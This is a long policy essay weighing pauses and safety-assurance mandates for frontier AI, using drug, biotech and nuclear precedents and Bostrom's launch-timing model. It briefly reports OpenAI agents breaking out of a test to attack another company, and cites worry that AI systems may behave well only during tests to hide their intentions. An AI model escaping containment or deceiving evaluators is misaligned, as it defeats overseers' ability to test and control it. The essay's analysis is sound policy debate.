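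*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that only better chips and growing investment drive AI forward, and that investors scare easily. If so, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, in which only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress. This argument is stronger against stopping the whole industry than against an assurance mandate, because under a mandate companies could keep selling their existing models while they waited. Short pauses do not seem to have frightened investors much so far. Parekh reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July, so it must have restarted after the first pause.

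Regulators also have reasons to keep withholding approval. People harmed by an approved drug blame the agency, but patients who die for lack of a blocked drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but none that he could find about a failure to approve one. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure.

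That pressure can change. AIDS activists protested against slow approvals in the 1980s, and the FDA accepted deadlines in 1992. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that 64% of the drugs approved in both America and Europe were approved in America first. Britain had been well ahead of America in the 1960s, so the FDA recovered from its excessive caution, but this took about thirty years.

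The required proof may also never arrive. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore complains that Anthropic has called for a slowdown without saying what would end it. Carlsmith points out that governments would find it easier to agree on a halt than on how to approve a restart. They might need an international body to judge whether each further step is safe, and its members might have to share algorithms they would rather keep secret.

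Some people want a very long delay. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes plans for a decades-long global pause, which supporters might strengthen during that time so that it could last indefinitely. Supporters of such plans would probably campaign to extend a 90-day wait, but the plans are not evidence that the wait would grow into a ban.

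### Would people forget about AI?

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

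This is a good reply to the claim that a halt would last forever, but a weaker one to the claim that it could last for decades, since people can remember a technology and still not allow it. Suppose a government has the same chance of lifting a halt each year.

| Chance of lifting the halt each year | Average length | Still in place after 10 years | Still in place after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
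| 50% | 2 years | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 5 years | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 36% |

Even with a 5% chance of ending each year, the halt would almost certainly end eventually, but many people alive at the start would die first. For AI, that chance would probably rise over time, because better methods make controls on chips less effective. This limits how long a halt can last, but the halt might end because people evade it before anyone has made AI safe.

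One worry about a pause is that nobody could tell when it was safe to end it. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that, if so, nobody can tell when it is safe to keep making models more capable either. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats continued development as the safe default, but it doesn't help a regulator decide when to end a pause.

### Would AI come back in worse hands?

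In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects AI development to resume after a halt, but on worse terms. Leicht thinks the world has been lucky so far, because development needs huge data centres that governments can watch, democracies control most of the supply chain, and several private companies lead the field rather than a government or a monopoly. Leicht expects that if America alone stopped, chips, money and talent would regroup elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic governments.

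An international treaty could prevent this, but Leicht doubts that Congress would wait for one. Leicht expects politicians to pass the popular domestic measures before an election and leave the treaty for later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. The bill would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, but Leicht replies that supply chains can move and that many chips are already abroad.

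*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause as replacing our current path with a random one, when its purpose is to buy time to improve the current one. Leicht accepted that the essay had not developed this point well, and explained that AI companies might not survive the financial shock of a pause and their chips might go to other uses, but everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. In Leicht's view, the next attempt might come from a government, or use methods that need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

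Leicht's argument is strong against a halt long enough to ruin the leading companies, but an assurance mandate need not do that if it lets them keep their customers, staff and computing power. A company could also plan its own restart. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) favours a pause in which the company moves its researchers to safety and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Irving accepts that companies may struggle to commit to such a plan, because they would have to judge their rivals' behaviour from ambiguous evidence.

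### Why biologists resumed so quickly

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, about new ways to splice DNA from one organism into another. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They feared the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. No law enforced the moratorium, but scientists seem to have followed it.

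In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. America's National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

The moratorium ended quickly partly because the scientists who called it wanted to do the research themselves. Their letter asked for a meeting early the next year, so everyone had a date to work towards. The moratorium also did not restrict most biology research, so researchers could keep learning.

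Probably most important, the scientists at Asilomar matched the precautions to the estimated danger rather than requiring proof that the experiments were safe. Riskier work needed a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. An AI regulator could similarly let developers study an unproven model under strict containment. But AI developers have no form of containment as dependable as a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test to attack another company.

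Other pauses in biology also ended, but late. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months. It then extended the halt, and allowed the work the following February after a panel of residents studied the question. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could help bird flu spread between mammals, but it lasted a year. The American government stopped funding some research of this kind in October 2014 and did not resume until December 2017.

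### Why America stopped building reactors

American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors a year in the early 1970s. They then ordered none for about thirty years after 1978, and cancelled more than 100 existing orders. People who fear that AI regulation would become permanent often cite this as a warning.

Regulation was one cause. Safety rules multiplied in the 1970s, sometimes forcing builders to redo finished work, and they grew stricter after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But orders had collapsed several years before the accident. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years. After the oil shock of 1973 it grew by 2% to 3% a year, so utilities needed far fewer new power stations of any kind. High interest rates also made it expensive to borrow for a plant that took a decade to build.

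Nuclear plant construction costs rose for several reasons. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Stricter rules can also require more supervision, so these findings do not cleanly separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

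In 2012 the nuclear regulator licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of the V.C. Summer reactors abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. American companies had little recent experience of building reactors, so this is some evidence that an industry that stops for decades finds it hard to restart, even with permission. AI companies would lose less of their skill if they kept improving and selling existing models during a delay.

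California's nuclear law is closer to an assurance mandate. Since 1976 it has barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste permanently. America still had no such disposal site in 2025, and the ban was still in force. Wisconsin and Kentucky ended similar bans in 2016 and 2017 by dropping the waste condition, which nobody had met. Legislators could likewise end up dropping a requirement to show that an AI model is safe before anyone has met it.

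Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 Fukushima accident ended slowly and only in part. Operators gradually shut down all of the country's remaining reactors after the accident. In 2013, a new regulator set stricter safety standards that existing reactors had to meet before they could restart, and the first reactor restarted under them in August 2015. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and had restarted only 14 by the end of 2025, though owners had also chosen to retire many of the others.

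### What did replacing nuclear power cost?

Germany closed almost half of its reactors soon after the Fukushima accident and the last of them in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to Germans of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the study estimated about 1,100 of these deaths a year.

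*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2021) found that after the Fukushima accident, Japan's switch from nuclear power to imported fossil fuel raised electricity prices, and people used less electricity as a result. The researchers estimated that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths in very cold weather from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. At the same rate nationwide, the total would be about 4,600. They judge that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself.

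These studies show that a safety measure can cause more deaths than it prevents, and that those deaths can continue for years without the government reversing the measure. But both countries shut down working power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead, which is closer to withdrawing an AI model that hospitals already use than to delaying a new one.

### Deadlines for the regulator

A legislature could require the regulator to decide by a fixed date. For most new drugs, the FDA makes a two-month initial check, then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. These deadlines helped cut review times greatly, but the FDA can meet them by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, so they don't limit how long patients wait for it.

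Deadlines can also lead to worse decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for these drugs as for others. FDA staff disputed the data, and the corrected results were weaker. Faster review as a whole still seems to have saved more years of life than it lost.

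American drug law once set the FDA a stricter deadline. From 1938, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied, unless the FDA objected or postponed the date. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the application incomplete and repeatedly restarted the 60 days until the drug's link to birth defects became known. If she had run out of time, the drug would have gone on sale. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

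Permission is still automatic for clinical trials. A company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA stops it. This is less dangerous than automatic permission to sell a drug, because few people take the drug in a trial and doctors watch them closely. An AI law could similarly allow a small, supervised trial to go ahead if the regulator hasn't responded, while general release waits for a decision.

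### Expiry dates and escape hatches

A sunset date ends a rule unless legislators renew it. This puts the work on those who want to continue the delay, but it doesn't guarantee that the delay will end. Since December 2015, America's annual spending laws have barred the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The ban expires with each spending law, but Congress has kept renewing it. However, few companies or patients lobby against that ban, while an AI company with billions of dollars at stake would lobby hard against a delay.

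An escape hatch lets the regulator suspend a standard for a limited time when nobody can meet it. This would keep AI models available but leave the risk in place. The suspension may also last longer than planned, as the Clean Air Act's one-year suspension did.

Legislators could also tie the end of a delay to an event. Lifland wants America to pause while it negotiates with China. The pause would end if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and America would then resume as slowly as it could without losing. This protects America's lead better than a fixed date does, but someone has to decide when the talks have failed, and negotiations can last for years.

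### Early access and work on safety

Under expanded access, the FDA lets seriously ill patients who have no good alternative take a drug that is still in trials. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *Expanded Access of Investigational Drugs*, found that the FDA allowed more than 99% of these requests over ten years. The manufacturer must also agree to supply the drug, so patients with FDA permission do not always receive it.

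Accelerated approval goes further. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for general sale on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirms that they help patients. *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (Beaver et al., 2018) examined 93 of these approvals for cancer. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 55% of cases, after a median of 3.4 years. Patients therefore got many useful drugs several years before the benefit was confirmed.

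Patients also got drugs that may not have worked. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years each in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). Only 20 showed a clinical benefit in later trials, but the FDA converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine became permanent without that evidence. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Results from a large trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

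An AI regulator could allow restricted release to vetted hospitals, laboratories or security teams, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model. That would deliver some of the most valuable uses early and produce evidence about how the model behaves. Experience with accelerated approval suggests that the regulator should set the conditions for withdrawal beforehand, because it is hard to withdraw a product that people already use. Restricted release, like keeping a model in-house, protects people better from misuse than from the model itself.

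A mandate could exempt safety research from the delay, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. The exemption would limit what people lose and make the delay more likely to end, because researchers need to study capable models to learn how to show that those models are safe. For example, if the chance of finding an acceptable safety case were 2% a month without such research and 5% a month with it, the exemption would cut the average wait from 50 months to 20. But the regulator would have to police the exemption, because much safety research also makes models more capable.

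### What a firm limit costs

None of these provisions can guarantee both a short delay and a safe model. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each month of producing an acceptable safety case, and the law allows release after a fixed time limit even without one.

| Limit on the delay | Average delay | Chance of release without assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 74% |
| 1 year | 9 months | 54% |
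| 2 years | 14 months | 29% |
| 5 years | 19 months | 5% |
| No limit | 20 months | 0% |

A five-year limit prevents an endless delay and weakens the assurance only slightly. A six-month limit shortens the average delay by another 14 months, but the developer then releases the model without assurance in about three-quarters of cases.

The table probably makes limits look better than they are. A developer that knows it can release the model after a year has less reason to spend money on a safety case. If its monthly chance of success fell to 2%, the chance of an unassured release under a one-year limit would rise from 54% to 78%. If the science for a convincing case is ten years away, every limit in the table ends in an unassured release.

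A legislature can soften this choice by deciding what happens when the deadline passes. It could let the developer release the model only to a restricted group of users, or require elected officials to vote on each extension and publish their reasons. A vote would make it harder for an agency to prolong a delay merely to avoid blame, but it would also let a company lobby for approval after failing to show that its model was safe.

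## When is waiting worth what it costs?

Waiting is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm, by reducing the risk of catastrophe, than the delay causes. If superintelligence would prevent almost every death, and only people alive today count, a one-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. A much smaller cut is enough if the delayed system would do less good, or if future generations count too. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of waiting would make AI.

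### Launch now or never

Bostrom has built the most detailed model of this choice. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

In his simplest case, where the choice is to launch now or never, people have 40 years left without the system and about 1,400 with it. Bostrom gets the 1,400 from the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

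**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

Bostrom told a reader that the 97% figure only shows when life expectancy rises and does not mean that such a risk is acceptable. The simple case also leaves out the option of launching later with a safer system, which a mandate provides.

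### The stopping rule

Suppose people die at a rate *m* each year without superintelligence, and safety research lowers the risk of a launch at a rate *k* each year. If the risk is now *p*, waiting a little longer has one cost and one benefit:

- Some people die before the launch, and they miss a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The cost is m × (1 − p).
- The launch becomes safer. The benefit is k × p.

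It is best to wait while the benefit is larger, and to launch when the two are equal:

**p = m ÷ (m + k)**

Bostrom sets *m* at 0.025, because a constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years. If *k* is 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year, and the time to launch is when it reaches 0.025 ÷ 0.125, or 20%. If *k* is 0.5, the risk falls by about 39% a year, and the time to launch is when it reaches 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or 4.8%.

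| Risk at the start | Best wait if k = 0.1 | Best wait if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5 weeks |
| 20% | None | 2.9 years |
| 50% | 9.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 80% | 13.9 years | 5.6 years |

Faster safety research makes it worth waiting for a lower risk, but the wait can still be shorter because the risk falls sooner. If the risk starts at 50%, launching at once gives each person a 50% chance of seeing a successful launch. The best wait raises that chance to 64% if *k* is 0.1, and to 85% if safety research is faster and *k* is 0.5. Speeding up safety research can therefore do more good than choosing the right length of delay. If *k* is only 0.01, it is best to launch even at a risk of 71%, because people keep dying while the system hardly gets safer.

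The rule ignores the value of the years people live before the launch. Bostrom's full version includes it by subtracting *m₁*, the death rate after a successful launch:

**p = (m − m₁) ÷ (m + k)**

With 1,400 years of life after a launch, this lowers the 20% threshold only to 19.4%. With 60 years, the threshold falls to 6.7%. In that case, someone facing a 20% risk that falls at a rate of 0.1 should wait 11 years instead of launching at once.

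Both versions assume that everyone knows the risk, that it falls at a steady rate, and that all of it comes at the moment of launch. They also use a death rate that is too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. The model's average remaining lifespan is correct, but too many of its deaths come early, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With *m* at 0.0075, the two thresholds fall from 20% and 4.8% to 7% and 1.5%. For a 20% risk with *k* at 0.1, the best wait rises from zero to about ten years, or somewhat less because today's population would age in the meantime. Bostrom's model therefore overstates the harm of short delays, even for someone who counts only people now alive.

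The best launch date also depends on age. With *k* at 0.1, a 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying each year should want the risk to fall to 0.7% before a launch, while an 80-year-old with a 5% chance should accept a risk of 33%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off, including the old and the sick, would usually favour an earlier launch.

### What a three-month delay has to achieve

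If superintelligence would prevent nearly every death, a three-month delay would lead to about 15.5 million deaths, or 0.19% of people now alive. The delay would save more lives than that only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.19 percentage points. With *k* at 0.1, a three-month delay lowers a 20% risk by about 0.5 points, which is enough, but it lowers a 5% risk by about 0.12 points, which is too little.

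A much smaller cut in the risk of extinction would offset a delay to a frontier model whose treatments would eventually prevent 1,000 deaths a day. A three-month delay would lead to at most 91,000 additional deaths, so a cut of about 0.001 percentage points would be enough. But a model that can do so much less good can probably also do less harm, so there may be little risk to cut.

### Discounting and risk aversion

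Many people care less about years of life in the distant future than about the next few. If they discount the future by 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The launch then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35, and the threshold for a now-or-never launch falls from 97% to 44%.

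A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If that life is good enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want it soon.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. In his model, each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before. He uses a mild degree of risk aversion, drawn from studies of health decisions. Someone with those preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of the rest of their life.

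The table shows how long it is best to wait as Bostrom adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
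| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 7 to 11 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on values that no experiment can settle. With all the assumptions included, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%.

### A pause once the system exists

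Bostrom expects safety research to speed up when developers have a system ready to launch, because they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after the first 3.6 months and to about 10% after another year.

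It is therefore usually best to pause at this stage for between a few months and a few years. In one scenario, the system arrives in five years, and the risk falls 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If a more dangerous world doubled the death rate during the pause, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months. If other medical advances cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the 1.3-year pause would grow to 6.3 years.

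Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because he assumed progress would slow at those points. His model illustrates well why a pause is most useful while researchers are learning quickly, but it isn't evidence of how long that period would last.

When he also lets developers speed up the work before the system exists, he finds that it is often best to do so and use some of the time saved for the pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A mandate built on this principle would delay the full deployment of a finished system but not its training. That makes sense only if developers can safely keep and study the system during the pause, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that they can.

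### What tests add

In another version of the model, the risk is unknown at the start and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers test the system each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single test barely distinguishes them. Tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems. A test before any safety work would lower developers' average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, and raise it to about 80% if the system failed.

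The best policy is to launch sooner after good test results and later after bad ones. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%.

This favours an assurance mandate over a fixed wait, because a fixed wait delays safe and dangerous systems equally. But Bostrom assumes that the tests aren't misleading, and real ones may be. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points to growing evidence that AI systems are starting to understand their own situation, which could lead a dangerous system to hide its intentions. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass too often, and developers would launch too early. Bostrom also stresses that tests help only if a bad result can stop a launch.

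### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that his model assumes someone can choose a launch date, and that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of surveillance and control. A pause would also prolong the dangers of existing AI, which a better system might have reduced.

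Some of these dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead on safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban carries more risk of bureaucracy and of lasting too long, and a tightly enforced global ban could be the hardest to end. He thinks that, in theory, a rule allowing a launch once a system meets safety standards may be better than a ban, but that officials would struggle to write precise enough standards. This is also the main practical difficulty with an assurance mandate.

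### Do only people now alive count?

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of living forever.

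Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered, but thinks it deserves study as one part of a wider view. He also thinks voters and governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if people now alive lived happily.

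Caring even a little about future generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader re-ran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

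The stopping rule can include future generations directly. Suppose humanity's whole future is worth *F* times as much as the long lives of everyone alive today. A safer launch protects both, but the people who die during a short wait come only from today's population. The rule becomes approximately:

**p = m ÷ (m + k × (1 + F))**

When *m* is 0.025 and *k* is 0.1, the threshold is 20% if the future counts for nothing, 11% if it counts as much as people alive today, 2% if it counts ten times as much, and 0.25% if a hundred times as much.

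### Long lives and consent

Bostrom acknowledges that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. He also assumes that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in a hundred got them, and everyone else still had 40 years to live, the average remaining lifespan would be 54 years instead of 1,400. The highest acceptable risk, if the choice were between launching now and never launching, would then fall from 97% to 25%. Readers also objected that he leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent oppression by whoever controls the system. Including them would lower the acceptable risk further.

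Surgery is an imperfect comparison because the patient agrees to it and risks only one life. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they launch superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living 1,000 years. If this guess is right, Bostrom's model assumes far more tolerance for risk than most people have. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the model can inform the decision, whoever makes it.

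In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of humanity. A reader argued that most people would find the second morally repugnant, and that anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think the first even worse. Bostrom answered that people might reject the second for other reasons, because it involves deliberate killing and very unequal outcomes.

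### Is a blocked benefit a harm?

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argued in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another reader called this a forgone benefit, not a harm, arguing that people can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Barnett replied that a government that forbids a cure is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head than like a scientist who retires.

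The patient dies whether stopping the surgeon is called harm or a failure to help, but the label matters because most people demand a stronger justification for harm. Barnett has a point in calling it harm, because a mandate uses the force of law to stop a developer who wants to act. But a frontier model might endanger other people, which Barnett's surgeon does not. A closer comparison is a surgeon whose equipment could explode and destroy the hospital, and governments commonly require safety checks in cases like that.

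Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgements are reasonable if we count only lives. A ten-point cut is equivalent to saving about 800 million lives, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year, while a one-point cut is equivalent to saving about 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million or more who die in ten years. Barnett favours speed mostly because of two empirical beliefs, that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

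Barnett supports the second belief by pointing out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. As with driverless cars, this works when engineers can learn from small accidents, but not if a system's first serious failure leaves no chance to fix it.

### The long-run view

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Advanced technology could let people settle other galaxies, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of that time. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth ten million years of delay. The 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent because they start from different views of whose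 lives count.

On the long-run view, waiting is risky mainly because something else might destroy humanity first. That danger replaces ordinary deaths in the stopping rule. If other threats had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI risk fell by about 10% of its remaining level each year, the best time to launch would be when AI risk reached about 1%.

Barnett rejects this view for two reasons. The first is that people struggle to predict a policy's effects over decades, and cannot do it over billions of years. The second is that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably go on to build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that ended all complex life would leave nothing able to build one. The loss from AI would then be eight billion lives rather than the whole future.

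The second reason works only if an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Critics reply that the AI systems might not be conscious, which Barnett considers unlikely. Even if they were conscious, people who want humanity itself to continue would still see its extinction as a permanent loss. The first reason is more persuasive against exact claims about millions of years of delay than against the claim that extinction is permanent, which requires no detailed forecast.

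### What economists find

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Continuing is worthwhile while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones estimates that it is worth about six times a year's consumption today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them. How long to continue therefore depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with *γ*.

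| Value of γ | How long to use the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

If AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk, because they are then risking years of life to gain more years of life. This helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. The prospect of higher incomes alone justifies much less risk from moving fast than the prospect of curing ageing.

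*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares scenarios that range from human extinction to extreme abundance. Growiec and Prettner find that people should give up substantial resources to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and in some cases should prefer never to build AI that can do all human work. Diminishing returns also drive this result, because each increase in abundance adds less to welfare, while extinction removes all of it.

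Jones (2025) then estimated how much to pay for safety, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death for one person is worth about $100,000, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national output a year is probably justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations. The main assumption is that the money would reduce the risk substantially.

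If AI adds one percentage point to growth, keeping AI progress one year behind costs a $30 trillion economy 1% of its output, or $300 billion a year. A lasting one-year lag would therefore be within Jones's budget if it reduced risk as much as $300 billion a year of safety research would. Spending the money directly on that research might well be better, since faster research can do more good than a longer wait.

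In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied how quickly businesses should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up as society learns more about the danger. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly at first. The delay gives society time to learn more before the technology reaches industries that could not easily stop using it after a disaster. They also found that a single rule for every industry is generally not enough, which supports releasing an AI model for some uses before others.

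The argument for going slowly is strongest if society can learn about the danger without using the technology, for example through continued research. If people learn mostly by using it, as Barnett believes, slow adoption also slows the learning. Releasing it only to a few vetted users is a compromise between waiting and general release.
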